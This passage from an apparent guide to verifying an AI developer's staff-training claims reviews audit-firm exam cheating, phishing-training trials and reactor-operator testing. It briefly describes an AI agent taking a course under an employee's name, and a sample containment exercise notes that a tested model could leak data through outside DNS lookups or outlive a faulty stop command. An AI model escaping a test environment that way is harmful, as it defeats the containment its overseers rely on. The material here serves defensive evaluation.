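The number of these steps a practitioner takes depends on the level of assurance. Under the IAASB's standard for assurance on non-financial information, limited assurance on Larkfield's completion rate might mean interviewing the training team, reading the enrolment rules, comparing this year's rate with last year's and following up anything odd. The practitioner would then report that nothing had come to their attention to suggest that the figure was materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would have to work out where the figure could go wrong and gather enough evidence on each point. That probably means taking most of the eight steps and testing who can edit the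 log. The practitioner would then give a positive opinion that the company had stated the figure fairly.

Both opinions cover only "material" errors, those that could affect a reader's decision. Ten missing people would barely change a rate for 2,000 people but would change a rate for 60 substantially, so Larkfield and the practitioner need to set a much tighter threshold for the high-stakes roles.

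Many technology companies already have an auditor look at some of their training records as part of a SOC 2 examination. In this examination, the auditor uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to report on how a service company protects its customers' systems and data. One criterion covers how the company attracts, develops and retains competent people. The company writes its own controls to meet the criteria. A typical control requires new staff to complete security-awareness training within 30 days and all staff to repeat it yearly. For a type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months, by inspecting the completion records of a sample of employees.

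A SOC 2 examination provides reasonable assurance, but only about the company's controls as a whole. Auditors often pick around 25 people to test a training control. By the formula above, 25 clean records rule out only an exception rate above about 11%, which may be adequate for one control among a hundred but is weak evidence for a claim of 99%. The course also usually covers phishing, passwords and customer data rather than test environments. Still, a type 2 report lists each control, the auditor's test and any exceptions. Companies generally show these reports only to customers, under a confidentiality agreement, but a verifier who can obtain Larkfield's can see whether the training control covers contractors and whether staff have missed the training before.

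### Audit firms whose staff cheated on training tests

The best evidence on what a record audit can miss comes from the large audit firms. Regulators found that many of the firms' staff had cheated on the tests at the end of compulsory courses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, brought the first big case.

KPMG's American firm gave its auditors three attempts at each test. After a third failure they had to retake the course and could not do audit work until they passed, and they understood that failing could reduce their pay. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), those who had passed emailed colleagues images of their answers or gave them printouts. Junior staff did most of this sharing, but partners who led audits also asked their subordinates for answers. Until November 2015, the web link to each test also contained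 its pass mark, as in "MasteryScore=70", and auditors could lower the mark by editing the link. Twenty-eight people did this four or more times, and some passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct.

The order doesn't give the total number of people involved or explain how KPMG first heard of the cheating, though it notes that nobody had reported the answer sharing to the firm's ethics hotline. KPMG itself alerted the SEC and admitted the facts, but some of its partners were less open with the firm. One encouraged a colleague to delete text messages and claim it was an accident. Another denied in a written questionnaire ever sending or receiving answers, although he had received them seven times and sent them three times. Some of the tests were for courses that the SEC had ordered KPMG to provide after an earlier failed audit. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit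 Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) explains that the penalty also covered a separate scheme in which senior staff used stolen information about upcoming inspections. Oddly, part of the SEC's remedy was a training input, since it required every audit professional to take at least 12 hours of ethics and integrity training a year.

Auditors at EY's American firm cheated on tests in two separate rounds. In December 2014 an employee reported a software flaw that let people pass a test with as little as one correct answer, and EY found that over 200 auditors had exploited it between 2012 and 2015. EY disciplined them and put warnings on its tests but, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022), added no controls to detect cheating. Between 2017 and 2021, 49 of its auditors sent or received answer keys to the ethics exam for certified public accountants, and hundreds more cheated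 on courses they needed to keep their licences. Many later told the firm they had cheated because of their workload or because they could not pass after several attempts.

On 19 June 2019, two days after the KPMG order, the head of EY's American firm warned all staff against sharing answers. After that warning, 91 auditors asked for, used or shared answer keys. Also on 19 June, the SEC asked EY about complaints of cheating, and an employee reported that a colleague had emailed them answers to an ethics exam. EY's reply the next day described five old cases and left out the new report. Its senior lawyers knew of the report by 21 June, but the firm never corrected its reply, and the SEC found out nine months later from another regulator. EY admitted the facts and paid $100 million, according to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022).

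The other regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign audit firms. Its case against KPMG's Dutch firm is the most relevant to a record audit because the training system worked as designed. The PCAOB's *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024), an order against the firm's former head of assurance, describes online platforms that logged when each person opened and finished a test. The firm credited a course only to people who had passed. But it monitored only completion, and from 2017 to 2022 hundreds of staff emailed each other questions and answers or sat tests together. Ho (2024), in *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands*, puts the number at more than 500. Hogeboom had subordinates sit with him while he took tests. The chairman of the supervisory board left halfway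 through one test for a meeting, and a member of staff finished it for him.

In March 2022 KPMG Netherlands told the PCAOB that it had not investigated answer sharing because there were no signs of any. Both of the firm's boards received that reply for approval, and each had a member who had cheated. The firm repeated the statement in June. A whistleblower came forward in July, and the firm then wrongly told the PCAOB in three more replies that it had known nothing before July. A second whistleblower exposed Hogeboom in June 2023. The $25 million fine was the largest the PCAOB (2024) had ever imposed, and by then the regulator had sanctioned nine firms over answer sharing since 2021. KPMG Netherlands and Hogeboom settled without admitting or denying the findings.

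From November 2022, while KPMG Netherlands was still under investigation, the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, asked other large firms about cheating among their staff. Deloitte, PwC, EY, BDO and Mazars all said they had no signs of it, according to the Dutch publisher Nextens, but regulators later found cheating at all five. The PCAOB (2025) found that hundreds of people had cheated at each of the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY between 2018 and 2022, and it would have fined all three much more if they had not cooperated so fully. The AFM's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2025) describes cheating on nine tests at BDO between 2018 and 2023. An earlier AFM decision with the same title covers five tests at Mazars, now called Forvis Mazars. Some details of the firms' warnings in the table come from Ho's *US Regulator Fines Dutch Affiliates of Deloitte, EY, PwC $8.5M*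 (2025), which quotes the three PCAOB orders.

| Dutch firm | Fine | People who cheated | Warnings or rules about sharing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | $3 million | Hundreds, including senior leaders | On some tests from November 2019; on all compulsory audit and compliance courses only in 2022 |
| PwC | $3 million | Hundreds, including senior leaders | On some tests from August 2020; still missing from some compulsory courses at the end of 2022 |
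| EY | $2.5 million | Hundreds, including partners | A declaration on some tests from June 2020; on all compulsory audit and compliance tests by mid-2021 |
| BDO | €765,000 | Several hundred, at all levels | A general code of conduct, with nothing specific on exams |
| Forvis Mazars | €446,000 | Almost 100, at all levels | A general code of conduct, with nothing specific on exams |

### What the verifier could have caught

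Step 6 would have exposed some of this cheating if the firms had kept the raw scores. A verifier who compared those scores with the official pass mark should have noticed that people at KPMG had passed with under 25% and people at EY with a single correct answer. Larkfield's verifier should therefore ask for every answer and recalculate who passed.

An audit of the training records would have missed most of the answer sharing. Each person had an account, a dated completion and a passing score on the correct version of the test, which would have met even the strict definition of completion in Larkfield's rewritten claim. A sample of 299 such records would have shown no exceptions, and the verifier would have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% were false. Joint sittings might have left some trace, such as two people finishing the same test within seconds of each other, but a partner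 helped by someone in the next chair would have left none.

Where the regulators explain how the cheating surfaced, they credit whistleblowers or their own questions. They describe no case in which a firm found it through routine checks of its training records. BDO received no internal reports during the six years of cheating, but staff came forward once it announced an investigation. So a verifier at Larkfield should probably announce the audit to all staff and give them a confidential way to report cheating, even if the existing hotline has received no reports for years. Larkfield's management may also sign a statement that it knows of no cheating. Given the KPMG Netherlands case, that statement deserves little weight unless somebody has checked for cheating.

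These cases don't show how common cheating is. The orders refer to hundreds of people without giving the number who took the tests, and the firms came under investigation because somebody already suspected a problem. The cases also don't show that the people who cheated were bad at their jobs. The AFM reduced the fines for BDO and Forvis Mazars partly because tests played a small role in those firms' training and the consequences seemed limited. But the AFM also considers cheating incompatible with demonstrable competence, which is what matters to a verifier. Cheating does little harm if the test is a minor part of the training, but if the completion rate is the developer's main public evidence that its staff are competent, cheating removes most of that evidence's value.

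AI developers might see less answer sharing than audit firms, whose staff risked their pay and their right to do audit work if they failed. Larkfield has good reason to set similar stakes for the 60, though, by letting nobody configure a test environment before passing the course. An engineer due to start on Monday would then have a strong motive to borrow a colleague's answers on Friday, so the test needs better protection than a quiz for the whole company.

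Using an outside examiner does not prevent cheating by itself. Three of the five tests on which Forvis Mazars staff cheated, and four of the nine at BDO, came from professional bodies. A developer also cannot count on warnings to deter cheating. The overwhelming majority of the people who shared answers at KPMG Netherlands did so at least once after the American case became public, although nobody knows how many more would have cheated without that example.

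### AI tools that take the course

Employees who get answers from a colleague risk that the colleague may talk, and they usually leave messages that investigators can find. Employees who use an AI system avoid both risks. A chatbot can answer most multiple-choice questions about company policy once someone pastes in the course material. An AI agent that controls a web browser can also open the course, move through the slides and complete the quiz under the employee's name. If the employee tells it to pause on each slide, the completion time will look normal. Two people who use the same tool may also not give the same wrong answers.

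In February 2026 the press reported that KPMG's Australian firm had fined a partner A$10,000 for using an AI tool to answer the test in an internal course on how to use AI. Nobody seems to have measured how common this kind of cheating is, and measuring it would be hard because a careful user leaves little evidence. Staff at an AI developer have better AI tools than most people and use them all day, so a verifier shouldn't assume that they will complete compulsory quizzes without them.

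Examining bodies have started to move tests back into supervised rooms. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which examines accountants in many countries, announced in December 2025 that from March 2026 candidates could sit its exams remotely only in exceptional circumstances, because cheating methods were advancing faster than its safeguards. The rules may also need to be broader. The AFM's *Sectorbrief verwachtingen rondom examenfraude* (2024), a letter to Dutch audit firms, counts any dishonest behaviour during a course as exam fraud, as well as dishonesty in the test. Under that definition, an employee who has an AI agent go through the slides has cheated, even if they then pass the quiz honestly.

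An AI developer whose staff use its own models at work may have a source of evidence that the audit firms lacked, namely logs of what staff asked those models to do. Searching the logs for the text of the quiz questions could show who pasted them in, but it would miss anyone who used a competitor's model on a personal phone. Staff might also reasonably object to the search unless the company had warned them. Supervised testing is simpler for a small group. Larkfield could test all 60 people in high-stakes roles in three sittings of 20, in a room without phones or AI tools, with questions drawn at random from a large bank. Testing all 2,000 staff this way would take 100 sittings, which is probably not worth the trouble for the company-wide course.

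## What completed training does and does not show about competence

Suppose the audit confirms that all 1,980 people in Larkfield's records completed the safety course without copying answers. The verifier still doesn't know whether they can do their jobs safely. Researchers have studied how far training changes what people do, mostly among office workers, nurses and other ordinary employees. The results depend a lot on the kind of training and on what the researchers measured afterwards.

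### Kirkpatrick's four levels

People who evaluate training usually sort their evidence into the four levels that Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959. The definitions in the table follow *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003), and the examples are invented.

| Level | What it measures | Example at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | How trainees feel about the training | Engineers rate the course 4.5 out of 5 |
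| Learning | What trainees know or can do in a test | Engineers pass a quiz on isolating a test environment |
| Behaviour | How trainees perform on the job | Engineers look for open connections before real tests |
| Results | What the organisation gains | Fewer models reach outside networks during tests |

Hours and completions fall below all four levels. An attendance log shows only that the company delivered the course, whereas a satisfaction survey at least records what trainees thought of it. Larkfield's definition of "completed" is a partial exception because it includes passing a final assessment. That gives some evidence of learning, though not much if the quiz is easy and trainees take it immediately after the course.

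Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Arthur and colleagues see very little reason to believe that people who enjoy a course have learned more from it. Learning also seems to be necessary for a change in behaviour but not sufficient. Companies nevertheless tend to measure what is easiest. In a 2002 industry survey that Arthur and colleagues cite, 78% of organisations measured reactions, 32% measured learning and 7% measured results. (The paper gives the figure for behaviour as 9% on one page and 19% on another.)

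### The hospital trial

Phishing emails are disguised as messages from a trustworthy sender to trick the recipient into clicking a link or giving away a password. They are convenient for studying training because an employer can send simulated ones and record who clicks. The clicks are evidence about behaviour, which most evaluations of training lack.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed such an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the centre ran ten simulated phishing campaigns on more than 19,500 employees, sending each person one fake email a month. It randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page, a method known as embedded training. The page held either static text or an interactive exercise,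 and its advice was either generic or specific to that email. In the fifth group, the control, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

People in the training groups were 9.5% less likely to click than people in the control group, a difference of about 1.7 percentage points. The table shows four of the ten emails, and the last row gives each email equal weight.

| Pretext of the email | Share of control group who clicked | Range across the four training groups |
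|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.62% | 1.52% to 2.41% |
| Building evacuation | 11.67% | 8.25% to 9.32% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 16.37% to 20.07% |
| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 29.85% to 31.99% |
| Average of all ten | 13.76% | 11.89% to 12.18% |

The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. Across all staff, the rate ranged from under 2% for the password reset email to almost 31% for the vacation policy email. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

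The centre assigned the groups at random, so the 1.7-point difference is good evidence of the embedded training's effect. It measures the effect of the whole programme, including on the many people who never saw a training page because they did not click. Training that reached everyone might do more, but an employer that buys such a programme gets all of it, so the small figure is the relevant one. The title of UC San Diego's public summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, overstates the results, since the training did prevent some failures.

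#### The yearly course

The hospital also required all staff to take a yearly online course with videos and quizzes, much of it about phishing. Larkfield's safety course, like many courses with published completion rates, probably resembles this yearly course more than it resembles embedded training.

Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had completed the yearly course and whether they clicked. The odds of clicking fell by 0.2% for every 30 days since completion, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.4% to no change. Even a fall of 0.4% every 30 days would add up to less than 5% over a year, and the odds should rise as people forget the course. In an average month, about 16% of staff were overdue for the course, and they did not do significantly worse than those who had finished it in the past month.

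This result is a correlation, which is weaker evidence than the comparison of randomised groups. Everyone had to take the yearly course, so there was no untrained group to compare with. If the course had given everybody a permanent benefit, people who took it last week and people who took it last year would click equally often, as they did. Ho and colleagues argue from earlier studies that any benefit should fade, in which case the lack of a trend suggests that there was little benefit to begin with. That argument seems reasonable but is not proof. The safer conclusion is that a verifier could not have used completion dates to predict who would click.

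#### Time spent on the training pages

The embedded training probably did so little because few people read it. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people clicked the button at the end to mark the training complete in only about 24% of sessions. Fatigue does not seem to be the reason, since people completed repeat sessions about as often as first ones.

Making a course compulsory gets most staff to complete it, but they may not pay attention. About 84% of the hospital's staff were up to date with the yearly course, compared with the 24% who finished the embedded sessions, yet the yearly course had no visible effect on clicking.

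### A trial in which training backfired

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) reports an earlier trial at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A randomly chosen half were taken to a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and did something more dangerous, such as submitting a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155.

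A specialist firm had designed the page according to published good practice, so poor materials are not an obvious explanation. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the people who remembered the page said that it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Lain and colleagues suggest that the training may have created a false sense of security. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is little more than a plausible guess. AI developers should still take it seriously, because engineers could also leave a safety course believing that somebody else's monitoring will catch their mistakes.

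One trial found that embedded training helps and the other that it harms, but both found a small effect. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, about 6.1% of emails led to a click in the trained half and 5.2% in the other. Ho and colleagues also describe a smaller follow-up by Lain's team in which embedded training helped slightly, but no more than an email that only warned staff of the consequences of failing again. A reminder that phishing exists may therefore have provided most of the benefit.

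Lain and colleagues also tested a change to the email software. A third of the participants, chosen at random, saw no warnings on the fake emails and clicked 3,964 times. Another third saw a short warning above each fake email and clicked 1,427 times, or 64% fewer. The warnings appeared only on the fake emails, so some people may have learned that a warning meant a fake, and warnings would probably do less in normal use. Even so, the effect was much larger than any effect of training in either trial. The equivalent at Larkfield might be software that blocks a test from starting while an outside connection is open. A company that built this and shortened its course would probably be safer, even though it would have fewer training hours to report.

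### Why training needs a control group

Developers often try to show that their training works by comparing staff before and after it. The hospital's data show how misleading this can be. If the hospital had sent everyone the vacation email in January and the password email in August, the click rate would have fallen from about 31% to about 2%, and it could have reported a 94% improvement even if it had trained nobody in between.

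Larkfield could make the same mistake if its engineers faced a difficult exercise in spring and an easy one in autumn. Even with equally difficult exercises, average scores might rise because staff had seen the format before, because the weakest had left, or because a much-discussed incident at another developer had made everyone more careful. These changes would affect a control group too, so comparing it with the trained group isolates the effect of the training.

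Ho and colleagues think that missing control groups help explain why many earlier studies of phishing training reported larger benefits. They also point out that many of those studies used laboratory volunteers, who in one case spent 15 minutes on the material. A developer that cites research to support its course should therefore be able to show that its staff engage with the course about as much as the research participants did.

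### Evidence that training works

It would be wrong to conclude from the evidence so far that training is nearly useless. In the hospital trial, among people who had received interactive training, those who had completed a session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who had not. But the hospital did not choose at random who would finish. Those who did may be more careful in general, and careful people click less even without training.

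Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. If completion merely picked out careful people, those who completed the static pages should also have done better than those who did not, but they showed no advantage. The argument is good but not decisive, because finishing an interactive session required answering every question, while finishing a static one required scrolling down and clicking a button. The harder task may have selected more strongly for careful people. The researchers leave the question open.

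Whatever the reason for the 19%, more training was not associated with further improvement. People who spent more time on the pages were no less likely to click. Each additional static session completed was associated with an 18.5% higher likelihood of failing. This is also a correlation. Only people who kept failing could complete several sessions, although the analysis adjusted for previous failures.

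Phishing training may increase reporting more than it reduces clicking. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared about 4,000 staff at a financial technology firm. Those who had a lecture and an interactive exercise reported phishing attempts 37% more often than those with no training and 25% more often than those who had only the lecture, which implies that the lecture alone raised reporting by about 10%. Rozema and Davis call the effect modest, and a 37% increase could be as small as a rise from 10% of attempts to 14%. Still, one person's report can protect the whole company, while not clicking protects only that person's account. Larkfield has similar reasons to value an engineer who reports a colleague's open connection.

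#### Reviews of many studies

Arthur and colleagues combined 397 results on training in organisations from 162 sources published between 1960 and 2000. They left out studies that only compared one group before and after training. They expressed each result as *d*, the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

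The average effect on behaviour on the job was 0.62 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than about 73% of untrained people, a substantial benefit. By a standard conversion, the effect in the hospital trial was only about 0.06.

*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) covers only randomised trials of safety training published from 1996 to 2007. It includes 22, on subjects such as office ergonomics, farm safety and skin care for people who work with wet hands.

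| Evidence | Outcome | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur and colleagues, all results | Learning | 0.63 |
| Arthur and colleagues, all results | Behaviour | 0.62 |
| Arthur and colleagues, 17 results that measured both | Learning | 0.66 |
| Arthur and colleagues, the same 17 | Behaviour | 0.44 |
| Robson and colleagues, median | Behaviour | 1.09 |
| Robson and colleagues, median | Health (symptoms, injuries, illness) | −0.04 |

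The 17 results that cover both learning and behaviour are the most useful for a verifier, because they measure the same people on the test and on the job. The effect on behaviour is about a third smaller than the effect on learning. Arthur and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people don't always have the opportunity or support to use what they have learned. A quiz score will therefore tend to overstate how much a course has changed behaviour, even when the quiz is sound and nobody cheats.

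The median of 1.09 from Robson and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks, because six of the 13 effects behind it come from a single Swedish trial in which office workers received feedback on their working conditions. Counting each trial once would still leave the median above 1, but it would then rest on only five trials. The reviewers found no reliable effect on health, but the trials could easily have missed a real effect, because injuries are rare and most of the trials followed people for months rather than years. A developer would find it at least as hard to show that its training had prevented a serious AI incident, since it would hope to have almost no such incidents to count.

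These reviews may overstate how well ordinary training works, because researchers evaluate courses that somebody considered worth evaluating and journal editors tend to prefer positive results. All but four of the 397 results in the review by Arthur and colleagues came from journal articles. The effects also varied very widely between programmes, so the average of 0.62 shows that training can work but is little evidence of whether Larkfield's version 3 does.

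#### Whether hands-on training is better

Many people in the field believe that active training works better than passive training. A 2006 review by Burke and colleagues found that safety training had more effect when it engaged the learner more, through simulation or hands-on practice rather than lectures and videos. Robson and colleagues set out partly to follow up that review.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of training and education for the protection of workers*, which summarises the same project as the paper by Robson and colleagues, found insufficient evidence from randomised trials that one highly engaging session has more impact than one less engaging session. Arthur and colleagues found that lectures worked rather well despite their poor reputation. For tasks that mainly involve thinking, lectures alone had an average effect size of 0.71 on behaviour.

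Engineers still probably learn to configure a test environment better by configuring one than by listening to a lecture. But a verifier should not give Larkfield much credit for describing a course as "interactive", because the word could refer to anything from a realistic exercise to a slide with buttons.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) covers 53 academic reviews, published since 2015, of ways to make work safer. The smallest review included two studies and the largest 139, so a developer that cites a review should say how many studies the review included and how many of them concern training like the developer's own.

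### How long the benefit lasts

People forget what they learn in training, but their completion records stay the same. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people did better on security quizzes just after a course, but four or five months later did no better than before they took it. In one study, the improvement from a single session disappeared within a month.

Larkfield counts anyone who completed the course during 2025. If completions were spread evenly over the year and the benefit lasted five months, seven-twelfths of the 1,980 people, or about 1,155, would have lost that benefit by 31 December, and the completion rate would still be 99%. The five-month assumption comes from phishing quizzes and could be quite wrong for other skills.

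Arthur and colleagues provide some evidence to the contrary. The studies in their review measured behaviour an average of 134 days after training, and the length of the delay was unrelated to the size of the effect. But this compares different courses, and researchers may have waited longer to test the more durable skills.

Practice probably makes the biggest difference. An engineer who sets up a test environment every week rehearses most of the task and gets frequent feedback on it, but might stop a runaway test only once in five years. Larkfield's competence statement for the role covers both skills, but the second is more likely to fade between yearly courses. The verifier should ask when each of the 60 people in high-stakes roles last practised the rare parts of the job, not only when they last took the course.

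### When hours become the target

Companies that train their staff more may well have better security. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 organisations in South Korea in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. The training may have helped, but organisations that invest in training probably also buy better software and hire more security staff. Training hours could be a useful sign of a careful company even if the training has no effect.

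That sign becomes less reliable once outsiders reward companies for it. Suppose that a reporting framework began to rank developers by training hours per person, and Larkfield wanted to raise its average of six. It might consider two options:

- **An exercise for the 60:** Each person in a high-stakes role spends eight hours configuring environments with hidden faults. This adds 480 hours and raises the company average by about 14 minutes.
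- **A webinar for everyone:** All 2,000 people watch a one-hour video. This adds 2,000 hours and raises the average by a full hour.

The webinar raises the published figure more than four times as much as the exercise does, although the exercise would almost certainly do more for safety. Larkfield could raise the figure even further, at no cost, by relabelling its existing team meetings as training. A target also penalises good teaching, because the average would go down if the training team found a way to teach the six-hour course in three hours or let experienced engineers skip it by passing a test.

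Even an honest manager with a target for training hours and a limited budget will tend to choose the cheapest hours. A target for completion leads to similar choices, such as a shorter course, an easier quiz and unlimited attempts. It also gives staff a reason to finish without paying attention or, as at the big audit firms, to cheat. Ho and colleagues suspect that compulsory courses already encourage people to meet the requirement without engaging with the material.

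A voluntary framework can reduce the problem by asking for several figures that are hard to inflate together, such as training hours and test results for each role. It could also ask for hours without ranking companies by them, though journalists and rival companies would presumably rank them anyway.

### What the counts are good for

Training records are still useful, because a low completion rate is much more informative than a high one. Suppose that 99% of the engineers who can do their job safely complete a compulsory course, as do 97% of those who cannot, and that the verifier starts out 80% confident that a particular engineer is competent. Learning that the engineer completed the course should raise this confidence to only 80.3%, while learning that the engineer did not complete it should lower it to 57%. These rates are invented, but the pattern will hold for any course that nearly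 everyone completes.

Completion counts are most useful for showing who was not trained. If Larkfield's records show that only 45 of its 60 people in high-stakes roles completed the course for their role, the course cannot be the source of any competence the other 15 have. Those 15 may have learned on the job and be excellent, but the company has to explain how it knows that. The records also give the verifier 15 names to start with.

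Completion counts can also show whether an update reached the people who needed it. If Larkfield changes how engineers must isolate test environments after an incident, the verifier can check how many of the people who configure those environments have taken the updated course. Even a skilled engineer who hasn't taken it may still be following the old procedure. Measuring a course's effect also requires knowing who took it, since a trial is unreliable if half of the control group attended by mistake.

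### From hospitals to AI developers

None of the studies described here was conducted on the staff of an AI developer. Ho and colleagues warn that results from one healthcare organisation may not apply to every employer. Lain and colleagues think their findings extend to other large companies but are unsure about firms with very specialised IT staff, such as software companies.

Some of the differences should favour AI developers. An engineer who configures a test environment has more reason to pay attention to a relevant course than a nurse has to pay attention to phishing training, because keeping the model inside the environment is a large part of the engineer's job, while spotting phishing emails is a distraction from nursing. Technical skill might help too, although the evidence is mixed. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, people who used computers constantly in office jobs were not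 significantly less likely to fall for phishing than people who rarely used one, but they reported 22% of the fake emails, compared with about 10% for the people who rarely used a computer.

Other differences count against the developers. Phishing is an old problem with well-known warning signs, and experts can describe a good response. But frontier models change every few months, so a course on containing them may be out of date before anyone has evaluated it.

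The phishing trials probably apply best to general courses that a company makes everyone take, because such courses are much the same everywhere. Readers can't infer much about behaviour from a developer's report of 99% completion of such a course. The broader reviews are more relevant to training for a specific task, such as a workshop on finding weaknesses in AI agents, and they give some grounds for optimism about it.

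A developer could also run its own trial. Larkfield might draw lots to decide which half of its 60 people take a refresher course in March and which half take it in June, then give everyone the same test in May. Nobody would miss the training for long. (It should not do this with the course that first qualifies people for the role, since half of them would have to wait or start work untrained.)

A trial with 60 people can reliably detect only a very large effect. With 30 in each half, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 50% to 15%, but only about a 12% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, which is more than Larkfield's entire staff. Several developers could pool their results if they agreed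 on a common test. The May test would still show which of the 60 could do the task that day, whether or not the course had helped them.

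## Testing whether staff have the competence

Larkfield's rewritten claim still lacks one number, B, which is how many of its 60 people in high-stakes roles met their competence statement in a scored test. Finding B requires a test that competent people nearly always pass and others usually fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has examined reactor operators for decades, and many of its methods would suit an AI developer.

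### Designing the test

The test needs a written part that checks knowledge and a practical part in which the person carries out a realistic task. An applicant for an American reactor operator's licence has to score at least 80% on 75 written questions and pass an operating test, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Examination Schedule and Results*. The operating test is closer to the job, but written questions cover many more situations in the same time. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* adds that operators without a solid grasp of the fundamentals may perform badly when no procedure fits the situation.

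The NRC prefers questions that take at least two mental steps. One of its examples is what it indicates when a pump sounds as if it were full of marbles and its discharge pressure fluctuates. A weaker version is to define the same fault. Larkfield could show engineers a network log and ask which connection somebody left open, instead of asking what a firewall is.

Someone outside Larkfield should write the test tasks, because a training team that writes its own test will tend to test what it taught. But an outsider may not know Larkfield's tools well enough to write a realistic task. Larkfield's engineers could instead write a large pool of tasks, and the verifier could pick some at random and change the details. The nuclear industry does something similar. The NRC's *Initial Licensing Examination Performance Over Past 10 years* shows that power companies wrote 424 of the 462 exams given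 from 2008 to 2017. The NRC has to approve each exam, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 55.40 Implementation* it can refuse to let a company write its own.

Each round of testing needs new tasks. The NRC limits how many old questions an exam can reuse, because people who have seen a question need only recognise the answer. People at the plant who know an exam's content may not coach the candidates, and they sign an agreement to that effect before and after the exam. The NRC also warns that a simulator may keep recordings of a rehearsed scenario where candidates could find them. At Larkfield, the version history of the test's configuration files could reveal the test in the same way.

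**Supervision and AI tools.** An examiner should watch both parts. The device-free sittings already suggested for the 60 are enough for the knowledge part. The performance test should match the job, so staff should have the tools they normally use. Reactor operators, for example, may use the reference material they normally have in the control room, although they must know certain emergency actions by heart. If Larkfield's engineers normally configure environments with an AI coding assistant, they should have the same assistant in the test.

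The examiner then has to check that the assistant can't pass the test alone. If someone with no knowledge of the job can get full marks by pasting the task into the assistant, a pass isn't evidence that the engineer is competent. The task should contain at least one fault that the assistant tends to miss, and the examiner has to repeat this check whenever Larkfield changes the assistant. Where company policy forbids AI help, for instance because the assistant runs on the model under test, the examiner should forbid it too.

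Two people should score each performance separately and then compare results. Percentage agreement can be misleading when most people pass. Suppose each scorer fails six of the 60 staff and they agree on 54 people, or 90%. Nine people then failed with at least one scorer, but only three failed with both. Two scorers who each failed six people at random would still agree on about 49. Larkfield should therefore report how often its scorers agree on failures, and a third person should decide the cases where they disagree.

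In 1971, William Angoff, an American testing specialist, described a common way to set a test's pass mark. Several people who know the job imagine an engineer who is only just good enough, and each estimates the chance that this engineer would answer each question correctly. The panel averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the pass mark. If the total for a 40-question test is 31.2, an engineer must answer at least 32 questions correctly to pass.

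The NRC instead fixes the pass mark and adjusts the difficulty of the exam. It raised the mark to 80% after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, according to the NRC's *Chronology of Significant Events in Operator Licensing Since Three Mile Island*. Exam writers have to make each exam just hard enough that a minimally qualified applicant would score 80%. Larkfield could not simply adopt that figure, because 80% on an easy test may show less competence than 60% on a hard one. The Angoff method also leaves a record of the panel's estimates for a verifier to read. Its weakness is that experts forget what beginners find difficult, so the panel should see results from a trial run before it sets the mark.

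### A set-up with three errors

For engineers who configure test environments, the examiner might present a colleague's finished set-up and ask whether the test can start. The written plan lets the model reach two internal machines and nothing else. The engineer has an hour, the usual tools and no help from colleagues. The set-up contains three errors:

1. A firewall rule allows connections to a whole range of addresses, some of them outside the company, instead of the two machines.
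2. The server that looks up internet addresses passes unknown names to an outside server, so the model could smuggle out data in its lookups.
3. The stop command carries the identifier of last week's run, so it would not stop this one.

Nobody can pass without performing every action in the first three rows of the scoring sheet. The actions in the other rows earn points, and the last column lists the panel's Angoff estimates.

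| Action | Points | Expected of a barely competent engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Finds all three errors | Required | n/a |
| Refuses to start the test | Required | n/a |
| Changes nothing on any machine outside the copy | Required | n/a |
| Proves the firewall error with a trial connection | 2 | 1.7 |
| Proves the lookup error with a trial lookup | 2 | 1.2 |
| Runs the stop command and times the result | 2 | 1.6 |
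| Proposes a fix for each error that leaves the two permitted connections working | 3 | 2.1 |
| Writes a note that a colleague could act on | 2 | 1.3 |
| Reports no more than one correct setting as an error | 1 | 0.7 |

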